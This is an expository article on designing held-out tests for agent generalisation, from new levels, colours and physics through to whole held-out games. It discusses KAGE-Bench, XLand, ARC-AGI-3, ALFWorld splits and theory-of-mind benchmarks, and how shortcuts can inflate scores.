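Another of their experiments shows how misleading a score can be when the test includes no new levels. The agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next each time they completed one, much as in older Atari benchmarks. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

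An agent that does well on new levels has not merely memorised the old ones, but it may still rely on anything that holds for every level the generator can produce. CoinRun always puts the coin at the right end, so an agent that has learned to run right, without learning anything about coins, would pass on any number of new levels. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar shortcut in a newer platform game. A policy that held down "right" and "jump" at every step, and never used the image, completed 59% of its episodes. Jumping reduces reward in this game, and the policy's return averaged about −5,000, compared with roughly −120 to −290 for trained agents under their training conditions. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed this difference and might have judged the policy fairly good.

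### What a split by seed leaves unknown

In Procgen, a single seed sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. Suppose an agent solves 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones. The 25-point drop could come from unfamiliar backgrounds, wider gaps, or familiar enemies in unfamiliar places, and splitting the levels by seed doesn't show which.

Some features of an unseen level may not be new. Suppose a generator picks one of 50 backgrounds at random for each level, and the agent trains on 200 levels. The chance that a given background never appears in training is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 1.8%, so on average fewer than one of the 50 is missing. Nearly every "unseen" level then has a familiar background, and the test measures almost nothing about how the agent handles new ones. But the combination of background and layout will almost always be new. A split by seed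 in effect tests new combinations of mostly familiar parts, in proportions that the tester didn't choose and usually can't see.

According to Kirk and colleagues, the only real choice in a game controlled by seeds is whether to train on one seed, a small set, or all but a few. They think the last option, which is common with MiniGrid, tests for little beyond memorisation. They still recommend it as the default for reinforcement learning in general, because it improves on the older habit of testing agents on the task they trained on.

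Labelling the generated levels afterwards only partly helps. If wide gaps appear mostly in levels with dark backgrounds, labels aren't enough to separate the effects of the two features. Testers can separate them by controlling each feature directly.

### New colours and textures

A change of colour is the easiest case to interpret because the right behaviour stays the same. If the floor in DoorKey turns from black to purple, the agent only has to ignore the change. Success shows that its policy does not depend on the floor being black.

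Cherepanov and colleagues built their benchmark around changes of this kind. It has 34 pairs of training and test conditions, and within each pair only one visual setting differs, while the physics and the reward stay as they were. Any loss must therefore come from the agent's response to the picture. They trained ten agents on each pair with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The falls below are relative to the success rate under training conditions:

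| Background in training | Background in the test | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| black | purple | 92.2% |
| black | purple, lime or indigo | 98.9% |
| red, green or blue | purple, lime or indigo | 18.8% |
| one image | a different image | 9.6% |
| three images | a different image | none (a rise of 1.3%) |

The second and third rows have the same test backgrounds but very different results. An agent that has only seen black backgrounds has had no chance to learn that backgrounds vary, while training on three colours seems to be enough for an agent to mostly learn this. Whether a purple background is an easy or a hard test therefore depends on what the agent trained on.

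The worst losses came from filters over the whole picture, such as changes of brightness or hue. The success rate, averaged over nine filters, fell from 0.83 to 0.11. The agents travelled only about 12% less far than before, but they usually failed to finish. The policy that ignored the picture succeeded more than five times as often as the agents did under these filters.

The averages depend on how the pairs were chosen and how the runs were scored. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial run, to include both mild and severe failures, and they warn against treating the result as a universal ranking of difficulty. For every run they report the best score reached at any point in training, taken separately for the training and test conditions, which suits their aim of seeing whether an agent could close the gap at all. Someone who has to choose a version of the agent before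 seeing the test results should expect larger losses.

Many training methods randomly recolour or mask parts of the image. If this produces the held-out colours, they are no longer new to the agent. In KAGE-Bench, one such method improved on plain PPO in seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained. Testers should list the image alterations used in training next to the held-out colours.

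*VIGOR* (2026) compares several current methods under seven types of visual distraction, each in an easy and a hard version. With every method, returns tended to fall as the distraction grew stronger. A buyer can learn more from these graded results than from a single pass or fail, since the glare on a camera may be mild in one warehouse and severe in another.

### New combinations of known features

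Kirk and colleagues use the linguists' term *systematicity* for the ability to recombine familiar elements in new ways. Their example is stacking blocks in new configurations after learning the basics of stacking.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) fine-tunes a robot-control model on demonstrations of a green block being placed on a yellow one, never the reverse. In the test, the model is told to put the yellow block on the green one. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated the practised movement would fail every time, so success is evidence that the colour words affect what the robot does.

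A robot that ignores the instruction might still pass a test made up only of reversed orders, for example by always picking up the block nearest its gripper when that block is usually yellow. The remedy is to mix both orders in equal numbers and to place the blocks independently of the instruction. If an agent ignores the instruction and succeeds with probability *p* when the order is green on yellow, it succeeds with probability at most 1 − *p* when the order is reversed, because one stack cannot satisfy both. Its average success rate is therefore at most 50%.

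In games with more features, the tester has to choose which combinations to remove from training. For example, a version of DoorKey with six key colours, four room sizes and three door positions has 72 combinations. If training leaves out only red keys in large rooms with the door on the left, the agent has still met every pair of these features, so the new combination is a very small step from training. Leaving out red keys in large rooms wherever the door is makes the step bigger. Every colour, size and position must still appear somewhere in training, because otherwise the test mixes a new combination with a new value and either could cause a failure.

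### New object types

A test on "unseen objects" can be one of two kinds, because an object has both an appearance and a role. A new object may look different but have the same role as a familiar one, in which case the agent needs to ignore the difference in looks, much as with a new colour. If its role is different too, the agent has to find out what that role is, and the test must give it some way to do so.

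*Orca* (2026) tests the milder kind on a two-armed robot, and separates it from changes of scenery. For each of five tasks, the developers trained the robot on 200 recorded runs. One set of tests keeps the objects and changes the tablecloth or background. The other keeps the scenery and replaces the objects with related ones:

| Training task | Test with new objects |
|---|---|
| stack bowls | stack boxes |
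| take a tissue from its box | take bread from a bread machine |
| put a book on a bookshelf | put a cutting board on a kitchen shelf |
| stamp a sheet of paper | stamp a notebook with a children's stamp |
| scoop sugar into a mug | scoop candy into a paper cup |

Scoring new scenery separately from new objects is an improvement on a single "unseen" score. But most rows in the object tests change several things at once. The cutting board is a new object with a new destination, and the instruction contains new words for both. If the robot fails, the cause could be the grip, the shelf or the wording. To find out which, a tester could have the robot put a cutting board on the old bookshelf, and then a book on the kitchen shelf.

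KAGE-Bench has cleaner substitutions, although they change only appearance. When the player's character changed from a skeleton to a clown, the success rate fell by 8.3%. When it changed from a plain circle to a skeleton, the rate fell by 21.4%. Adding bystanders of 27 designs, all absent from training, had no effect. But when Cherepanov and colleagues added seven copies of the agent's own shape, the success rate fell by 92.0%, even though the agent had seen that shape in every frame of its training. (The comparison is loose, since the agent was a skeleton in one test and a circle in the other.) Unfamiliar objects may therefore be harmless, and a designer who holds out object types only because they look strikingly new could miss the large failures that familiar objects can cause in the wrong place.

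Elimination is the usual shortcut in tests with new objects. A robot can pick up a cutting board without recognising it if nothing else is on the table. Tests should therefore place other plausible objects within reach, including some that are familiar from training but wrong for the task.

### New physical settings

Gravity, weight and friction get less attention than appearance, partly because it is easier to change how a simulator draws a scene than to build one with adjustable physics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues listed in 2021, 29 could vary what the agent sees and only 19 could vary how the world responds to its actions. A tester who picks a ready-made benchmark is therefore more likely to test changes in appearance, whatever the agent's intended use.

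Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early systematic study of changed physics. They took six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and made three versions of each. In version D, the physical settings stay at their defaults. In version R, the simulator draws each setting from a range around the default at the start of every episode. In version E, it draws each one from the ranges just beyond. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to travel 20 metres, the settings are:

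| Setting | D (default) | R (random) | E (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Density of the torso | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction in the joints | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

They report three success rates. "Default" means training and testing on D, and "interpolation" means training and testing on R. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the success rates for training on D and testing on R, training on D and testing on E, and training on R and testing on E. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO with a simple feed-forward network scored 78.2% on default, 70.6% on interpolation and 48.4% on extrapolation. On Hopper, its three rates were 85.5%, 39.7% and 10.4%, but on the pole-balancing task the algorithm A2C reached 100% on interpolation and 93.6% on extrapolation.

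The direction of these results is as expected, but their size depends heavily on how Packer and colleagues set up the test. They chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in R and fail in E, so the 48.4% figure isn't a general estimate of how well agents extrapolate. In version E, every setting lies outside the trained range at once, so the score doesn't show whether the heavy torso or the weak motor caused Hopper's trouble. A single bad result also lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 10% have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%. A firm that already trains on a range of weights would want the result for R to E on its own.

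Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better than methods designed to improve generalisation. An important exception in their results was EPOpt, which concentrates training on the episodes where the agent does worst. Combined with PPO and a feed-forward network, it reached 85.2% at interpolation, the highest of any combination they tried. A2C was best at extrapolation, with 63.7% against 59.3% for EPOpt.

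An agent that passes such a test may have learned nothing about the physics. A feed-forward network receives only the current state, which does not show how heavy the torso is, so its successes must come from a way of moving that works across many weights. This may be enough for a delivery robot. If the robot should also notice that it is overloaded and slow down, the tester has to check whether its behaviour changes with the load, because the success rate doesn't measure this. More recent tests of this type have moved well beyond poles and carts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), for instance, has a single policy race 100 vehicles that it did not train on.

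### Factors with an order and factors without one

Weight, friction, room size and the number of enemies are ordered factors, while object type and game mode are unordered. With an ordered factor, the agent may be able to extend a pattern from training. Suppose a character has learned to jump gaps of one, two and three metres, with a longer run-up each time. For a gap of four metres, a still longer run-up is a reasonable guess. It may be wrong, since beyond some width no run-up is enough, but the training levels support it. An agent trained on keys, balls and boxes has no such pattern to extend when it meets a lever, because it can't work out what a lever does from what it learned about keys. This is a reason to rank extrapolation on unordered factors as the most difficult, as Kirk and colleagues do. They see no reason to expect standard methods to succeed with entirely unseen values of any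 kind. They think an agent would need knowledge carried over from related environments, suitable built-in assumptions, or a chance to adapt during the test.

The measurements don't fit this ranking neatly. Colour names have no order, yet agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8% of their success on three new colours. The robot finger in the study by Träuble and colleagues reached a sphere reliably after training only on cubes. Performance collapsed on Hopper's power, density and friction, which are all ordered. These results come from different tasks and agents, so they don't refute the ranking, but they suggest that it leaves something out.

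Part of the explanation may be that the network never receives the labels. A screen mixes its colours from red, green and blue light, so purple lies between red and blue in the numbers that reach the network. A new colour name could therefore be close to interpolation for the agent, even if it looks like extrapolation on a list of names. It matters more whether the new value changes what the agent should do. A purple background requires the same jumps as a red one, and a finger touches a sphere much as it touches a cube, but a heavier torso requires different forces. The lever is the hardest case because it has no place in any sequence and the agent must treat it differently from everything it knows.

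With an ordered factor, the tester can test in steps, say at 10%, 25% and 50% beyond the trained range, and report where performance breaks down. An unordered factor, such as object type, has no such steps, and a single held-out type might be unusually easy. It is safer to hold out several types, or to repeat the training with a different type left out each time. With six object types, the second option takes six training runs, which is practical for a grid world but often impractical for a robot.

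### New rules

A rule change keeps the same objects but alters what they do. In DoorKey, for example, a red key might open only blue doors. The agent has to notice that its usual method fails, find out what works instead, and do it. It can do this only if the test provides evidence of the new rule and enough time to adapt.

An agent can pass without learning the new rule in at least two ways. First, its old policy may still work. For example, if keys now break after three uses but no level has more than two doors, the change doesn't affect play. The tester can check for this by running the changed game with an agent that cannot adapt. Second, the agent may try every key. With three keys and one door, it needs at most three attempts to find the right key, or two on average if it tries them in random order. The tester should count attempts and compare them with this blind search, preferably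 over several doors, because an agent that has learned the rule will stop searching after the first door. Some tests have no objects and hold out the rules themselves. TAPE does this with cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trains agents only on original Atari games and tests them on variants. Most variants are simplifications, which keep the core of the game but remove some of its visual or strategic complexity. Others change things that shouldn't matter, such as colours. A player who understands the original game should do at least as well on a simplified one, so a lower score there can't be explained by greater difficulty.

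### Splitting tasks at the right level

Tasks for language-model agents usually come in groups, and the tester can hold out either tasks within the groups or whole groups. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters in two popular text-based environments. ALFWorld has six types of household task, and ScienceWorld has ten topics from elementary-school science. In both, the official test tasks are unseen but belong to the same groups as the training tasks. For example, an agent may have to heat objects that it didn't heat in training, but heating itself will not be new to it.

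Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on recorded runs of a scripted expert. It then solved 94.1% of the official held-out tasks in ALFWorld, more than the 89.6% of a rule-based expert. They took this as a sign that the official split is too close to training, and divided the groups into "easy" ones for training and "hard" ones that training left out entirely. The success rates of four fine-tuned models, in per cent, were:

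| Model | ALFWorld, trained groups | ALFWorld, held-out groups | ScienceWorld, trained groups | ScienceWorld, held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 14.1 |

The drop in ALFWorld is too large to be due to chance, even with only 61 held-out games. But the held-out groups are harder as well as new. Before fine-tuning, Ministral solved 8.2% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so some of the drop would probably have appeared whichever groups it had trained on. These agents also learned by imitating an expert rather than from reward, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning might show a larger or smaller drop.

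The paper mainly proposes training the agent to consult a library of earlier runs. The four models trained this way solved between 73.8% and 91.8% of the held-out ALFWorld tasks. But the library contained expert runs of tasks from the held-out groups, so the scores show only that the agent can follow examples of a kind of task it did not train on, and not that it can manage without them. That ability is useful wherever somebody can supply such examples. When Ferraz and colleagues emptied the library, the Ministral agent lost its advantage on ALFWorld over the same model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

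The official splits, which hold out tasks within each kind of job, are still the right test for a household assistant that will only ever do ALFWorld's six kinds of job with new objects. For that use, 94.1% is a good result, but it doesn't support a claim that the assistant can do new kinds of job. A developer who wants to make both claims can test the same agent on new tasks of familiar kinds and on tasks of new kinds, as long as the new kinds are kept out of training from the start.

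## Holding out whole games and domains

An agent that copes with new levels, colours and physical settings may still be able to do only one task. To find out whether it can do others, a tester has to hold out whole games, so that the test rewards results that earned nothing in training. Such tests can support much broader claims than a change of background can. They are also easier to design badly, because an agent can't pursue a new goal unless it has some way of knowing what the goal is.

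### What has to stay the same

Suppose a DoorKey agent is given a new game on the same grid, where the goal is to put a red box next to a blue one, but nothing it observes reveals that goal. The agent fetches the key, walks to the green square and scores zero. Almost any other agent would fail too, as with the hidden rule change described earlier. A fair test gives the agent some way to learn the goal. The tester can state it, in words or in a notation the agent learned to read during training, or let the agent discover it by trial and error.

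The same reasoning applies to the controls. If the tester also swapped "turn left" and "pick up" without any sign of the swap, a low score could mean that the agent can't play the new game or only that it hadn't yet relearned the buttons. Some changes make success impossible. For example, a network with six outputs can't choose a seventh action. Basic physics can vary a little more freely because an agent can see that a box slides further than expected, but it needs time to notice and adjust.

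The features a tester holds fixed limit what the test can show. If an agent masters many new games with the same buttons, camera and objects, the tester has learned that it can pursue new goals in that world, but not how well it would do in a world with different buttons.

### How XLand builds a task

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, ran an early test of this kind at DeepMind on a very large scale. Their simulator, XLand, is a three-dimensional playground with ramps, coloured floors and loose objects such as cubes and spheres. A task in XLand has three parts:

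- The *world* is the layout of floors and ramps, the starting positions of objects and players, and the gadget that each player carries. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.
- The *game* is a set of goals, one for each player.
- The *co-players* are the policies that control the other players. They may compete with the agent, help it or ignore it.

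Goals consist of simple statements that are true or false at any moment, which the paper calls atomic predicates. Each one applies one of four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) to players, objects or floors. "I am holding the purple sphere" is one example. There are 212 of them. A goal offers one or more options, and an option is a list of predicates that must all be true, or false if the goal negates them. In symbols, the reward in state *s* is

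$$r(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s),$$

where φ<sub>ij</sub>(*s*) is 1 if the *j*-th condition of option *i* holds and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied. The undiscounted return therefore can't exceed 900.

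The agent receives a first-person image, readings about what it is holding, and its own goal. It does not see the reward or the other players' goals. The controls, observation format, player movement and gadget effects are the same in every task. Objects have similar physical properties throughout, and all worlds use the same limited set of building blocks. XLand therefore meets the conditions for a fair test of new goals, because each new goal is written in a notation that the agent has already learned.

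### Keeping the test games out of training

With about 200 predicates, and goals of three options with three predicates each, there are more than 10<sup>37</sup> different two-player games. A randomly generated training game would almost never be identical to a test game, so "the agent never trained on this exact game" is a weak claim. Stooke and colleagues went somewhat further by treating games as the same if they differed only by a consistent swap of object colours. They made a set of games with no such duplicates, divided it into validation and test sets, and rejected any generated training game that matched a game in either set. They also rejected matching worlds.

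This rules out the most obvious near copies, but a training game could still differ from a test game by a single predicate. According to the main text, the validation set excludes games and worlds within a certain distance of the test set, but the appendix describes only the removal of matches. The rule also applies only to whole games, so a player's goal can appear in training as long as the opponent's goal is different.

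To choose the test games, they searched for games at each level of competitiveness and balance and included equal numbers from each, because games assembled at random are rarely fully competitive. They combined each of 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with each of seven co-players, including one that never moves, one that acts at random and several earlier agents, to make 11,746 test tasks. The test is broad, but an average over it doesn't estimate performance on any set of games that people want played, because nobody has specified such a set.

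Another drawback of the test set is that when an agent fails on an automatically generated game, it can be hard to tell what the game required. Stooke and colleagues therefore wrote 42 more tasks by hand and kept them out of training as well. Some are familiar games, such as capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. Others are physical puzzles, such as keeping a ball from rolling down a slope. Several use situations that the training generator could produce very rarely or never, such as a high platform with no ramp.

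### What the XLand agents scored

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each starting with guidance from the best agent of the one before. Training concentrated on games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. These are the results of the final agent, with no further training on the held-out tasks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Test tasks with any reward at all | 95% |
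| Normalised score at the 10th percentile of test games | 82% |
| Normalised score at the median test game | 112% |
| Average return on the 42 hand-written tasks | 585 out of a possible 900 |

The normalised scores compare the agent with the best mixture of a fixed set of earlier agents. A score of 112% therefore means the agent beat those earlier agents on the median game, but it doesn't show how the agent would compare with a person. The "any reward at all" criterion is also easy to meet, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

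According to the paper, the agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. The other 5% of test tasks, on which it earned none, mostly required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which Stooke and colleagues judged impossible. In one more task, a physics bug put the target out of reach. But whether the agent can control where an opponent stands depends on the opponent. In one hand-written task, a co-player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor. It never managed this without extra training. The paper's claim therefore holds for the generated test set but not for every solvable task in XLand.

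The agent earned some reward on 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks, including one that rewards it for staying where it starts. Three of the six tasks it failed required it to lead or herd another player. In the other three, it couldn't simply walk to its target. Training can also leave an agent with a false assumption. In a task with a chasm, for example, the agent fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place without an exit, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid one.

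The agent did better at the familiar games. In capture the flag, it usually took the opponent's cube and found its way back to base, which the previous generation often failed to do. When hiding, it moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and around to the far side of a platform.

Further training raised the agent's return on a range of hand-written tasks from 39% to 77% of the maximum of 900. This training took 100 million steps, or about half an hour, per task. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached 9%, so experience of many games helped the first agent learn a new one much faster. The 77% would matter more than the 39% to a buyer who has half an hour to train the agent on each new task.

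### New games or new combinations?

Every test game in XLand uses predicates that also appear in training, so these games test recombination, as defined earlier. It is less clear how far each combination lies from those in training, but a rough calculation gives some idea. The 212 predicates form 22,366 pairs, and the agent trained on about 700,000 games. If each training game had contained one pair, drawn evenly, each pair would have appeared about 31 times on average. The true distribution was uneven, but most pairs in a test game had probably appeared together in training, even though the whole game had not.

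Hide and seek illustrates the difficulty, because for the seeker it is closer to a familiar game with an unfamiliar opponent than to a new game. The seeker's goal is the single predicate "I see the opponent", and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent had the seeker's goal in some training games, in which the other player was trying to do something else. Players can't see each other's goals, so the seeker receives the same instruction in hide and seek as in those games. The difference is that its opponent now runs away.

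Some of these games are arguably new because a combination can require behaviour that none of its parts requires. In one hand-written puzzle, the agent must get a black cube and a yellow cube near the same purple cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. Putting one cube near another is routine for the agent, but here it has to arrange the cubes with the purple one in the middle. In the episode the paper describes, the agent kept rearranging the cubes until, after about 50 seconds, it came upon an arrangement that worked, and then it left them alone. It could not see its reward, so it must have recognised the solution from the image.

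A version of rock-paper-scissors gives reason for more caution. Each player chooses a coloured sphere to hold, and each colour beats one of the others. When the opponent always held the yellow sphere, which purple beats, the agent took the yellow sphere from the opponent and kept it instead of looking for the purple one. This also satisfied its goal. This counts as success at a new strategic game, but the agent may have needed only the grabbing it had already learned.

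A held-out game can therefore require only what the agent already learned to do in training. Before counting the game as new, a tester can identify what it requires that no training game rewarded, then check recordings to see whether successful agents did it. Holding out larger groups of games would also help, such as every game in which one player must stay out of another's sight. In XLand, however, holding out an entire relation, such as "behind", would go too far. The agent would almost certainly fail, and the failure would be uninformative, because the agent would receive a symbol it had never seen, with no reward signal from which to learn its meaning.

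### Rules that the agent has to discover

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, learns part of the game during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the company's Adaptive Agent Team extended XLand with rules that differ from task to task. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch and leave a third in their place. When the designers hide these rules, AdA has to find them by experiment. It gets several attempts at the same task and remembers earlier ones, while its network's parameters stay fixed. Its scores on held-out tasks rise over these attempts.

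This partly answers the doubt about recombination. If the agent can get a purple sphere only by bringing two particular objects together, interpreting the goal "hold the purple sphere" is not enough. It also has to discover that rule, which training could not have taught it. But the rules in AdA's tasks share a common form, and training on many such tasks teaches the agent what kind of rule to look for. Its results therefore show that it can discover new rules of a familiar type.

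### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, goes further by not telling the agent the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use some or all of five keys, an undo action and an action that selects a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The agent is told only that it is playing a game and that the aim is to win. It has to work out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

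Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The score for a completed level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the agent takes. The ratio *h*/*a* is capped slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels carry more weight because an agent is less likely to complete them by luck.

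The designers followed several rules when they made the games:

- Players should need only basic notions that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that things can be inside or outside others, that unsupported things fall, and that some objects pursue goals.
- Games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions. DoorKey would break this rule, because a picture of a key suggests a locked door.
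- Every game must differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection, which the designers checked in part by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them.
- Each game has several mechanics, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Making the same puzzle bigger doesn't count as a new level of difficulty.
- People must be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes without training, which the designers confirmed in trials.

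These rules keep a few things the same across games so that the goals and mechanics can vary freely. XLand's agents are given their goals and have to work out how to reach them, while agents in ARC-AGI-3 have to work out the goals too. This is still fair because playing the games provides evidence about both. When a player completes a level, for instance, it learns something about what counts as winning and can use that on the next level.

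The rules do not remove every advantage of experience. Somebody who has played hundreds of puzzle games will probably try the edges of the grid, look for repeated shapes and expect a new obstacle on each level. A language model that has read about such games or trained on them may do the same. The designers want to measure how an agent deals with a problem nobody prepared it for, but they can control only their own games, not what the agent has learned elsewhere.

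### Do abstract games predict useful work?

The designers base their case for these games on four skills that they believe make up intelligent action. An agent has to explore to find useful information, model how its surroundings work, decide what to aim for, and plan and adjust as it goes. An office assistant needs similar skills when it meets an unfamiliar booking system. It clicks through the menus, learns that confirming a booking locks the room, works out which arrangement of the calendar would satisfy everyone, and makes the changes in a sensible order. If the same skills decide the outcome in both settings, an agent that does well in the games should cope better with the booking system.

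This is an argument from shared difficulty, like the earlier one about heating hotels, but office work also involves difficulties that the games leave out on purpose. A booking system is full of words, its users have explained at least part of what they want, and doing the job well depends largely on knowing how offices work. An agent could be poor at discovering the aim of a silent puzzle and still be an excellent assistant. The paper provides evidence for this objection, since it describes coding tools built on frontier models as commercially successful, although the best such model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Models with very low scores were evidently still useful in a field where they had plenty of knowledge.

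ARC-AGI-3's designers reply that current language models can automate work only where they know enough about the field and their answers can be checked exactly. Programming often meets both conditions. On this view, ARC-AGI-3 tests what an agent can do when those conditions don't hold, which a test full of familiar material could not reveal. Leaving out language and knowledge is then a way to isolate the skills an agent needs in such situations.

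With this reply, a coding agent could be useful despite a low score, because the claim is now only that scores should predict performance in unfamiliar work with little guidance. There is less reason to expect them to predict performance in ordinary programming. Even in unfamiliar work, they may not predict performance very strongly. For example, the scoring penalises every extra action, but an office assistant can click through harmless menus with almost no consequence. The penalty makes more sense where an action may break something or use up a scarce material.

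The designers also argue that rising scores on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles, signalled the arrival of reasoning models and of agents that could do real programming work. These developments roughly coincided, but models were improving at many things in that period, so the timing doesn't show that the models ahead on ARC puzzles were also the most useful ones. The designers themselves believe that recent models did well partly because their training covered ARC-like puzzles densely. If so, part of the later rise in scores reflects preparation for the test.

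Another result in the paper is a reason not to rely on a single abstract game. Researchers built a harness, a program that manages what a language model sees and remembers, around three of the public games. When the designers tried it on other games, it raised the model Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. If success on one puzzle is such a poor predictor of success on the next, a score on a few puzzles is weak evidence of how an agent would do at office work. A claim about general skills needs many games with different mechanics.

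People can measure whether the scores predict useful work if the agents' scores differ enough to rank them. At release, the four models the paper lists scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too close together to rank them. With agents whose scores are further apart, a firm could give each one the same unfamiliar software, without a manual, and check whether their ranking on the games predicts their ranking on the software. It should also check how well an ordinary programming test predicts that ranking. If the programming test does just as well, the abstract games add little for that firm.

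### A held-out benchmark for the same skill

A tester can also hold out a whole benchmark that is supposed to measure the same skill as the training tasks. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) does this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In the typical problem, Anne moves a ball while Sally is out of the room, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the place where Sally last saw the ball.

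They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with about 7 billion parameters. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and following the required format earned another 0.1. The three training datasets had 900 examples each. HiToM has stories made from templates, with questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so they miss parts of what others say. ExploreToM has stories that a program designed to be difficult. They trained a separate model on each combination of one, two or three datasets, for a total of seven models.

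They held out all of a fourth benchmark, OpenToM. They also held out the FANToM questions that ask for a list of people, such as everyone who knows a certain fact, and the HiToM questions with four levels of nesting. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The untrained model in the comparison reasoned step by step before answering:

| Questions | Untrained model | After training | Models counted |
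|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, the question type used in training | 27.0 | 91.0 to 93.0 | the four trained on FANToM |
| FANToM, lists of people | 43.0 | 40.9 to 45.9 | all seven |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 | all seven |
| HiToM, four levels of nesting | 34.2 | 78.3 to 94.2 | the four trained on HiToM |

Training more than tripled accuracy on the practised FANToM questions but had no clear effect on OpenToM. The OpenToM score comes from about 600 questions, so each model's score has a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus 4 points. All seven results fall within that margin of the untrained model's score.

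The apparent improvement depends on how the untrained model is prompted. The trained models had learned to reason before answering, and the untrained model could get the same benefit from a change of prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, the untrained model scored only 29.6% on the lists, and every trained model beat that by more than 11 points. A tester who used this weaker baseline would have reported that a social skill had transferred, when the trained models had probably only learned a better way of answering.

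The list questions use the same conversations as the questions the models were trained on, so unfamiliar stories can't explain the failure. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models learned a rigid way of answering one type of question rather than a flexible grasp of who believes what. This is plausible, but lists also add a difficulty unrelated to beliefs, since a model may correctly track what each person believes and still leave someone out. Asking about the same people one at a time, in new words, would help separate the two explanations.

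The large gain on deeply nested HiToM questions looks like an exception. A model trained on questions with one to three levels of nesting scored 94.2% on four levels but only 73.3% on one. Deeper nesting should make a question harder, so Sarangi and Salam take this as a sign that the model exploited regularities in the templates, though they didn't identify them. Another of their results is less suspicious. A model trained on one and two levels scored 75.8% on both, 68.9% on three and 62.5% on four. We would expect that decline from a real skill that becomes less reliable with depth, though a shortcut could also produce it. Asking the same nested questions about new stories that don't follow the templates would test directly whether the model relies on them.

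The study covers one small model and at most 2,700 training examples, so it doesn't rule out teaching a general theory of mind with reinforcement learning. Larger models or more varied training might do better, as agents trained on more levels did in CoinRun. All four benchmarks are described as tests of theory of mind, but the model could score high on one without improving on another, so a shared label is not enough to establish relevance. A developer who wants an assistant to keep track of what colleagues know should therefore hold out more than one benchmark, and preferably some real conversations.

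### Unseen commercial and generated games

Commercial games offer variety that a research team would struggle to produce, and nobody designed them around a particular agent's strengths. SIMA 2, an agent Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is built on the language model Gemini. It follows instructions in ordinary language by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in games outside its gameplay training, including the survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. DeepMind also placed it in new worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a prompt.

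In a held-out game, the screen, keyboard, mouse and language stay the same, while the graphics, objects and rules change. DeepMind's main justification for using games is that virtual worlds prepare agents to act in the physical one. Both involve finding things, using tools and following directions. But slippery dishes, moving pets and limited batteries are much less common in commercial games, so the argument is stronger for understanding instructions than for handling objects.

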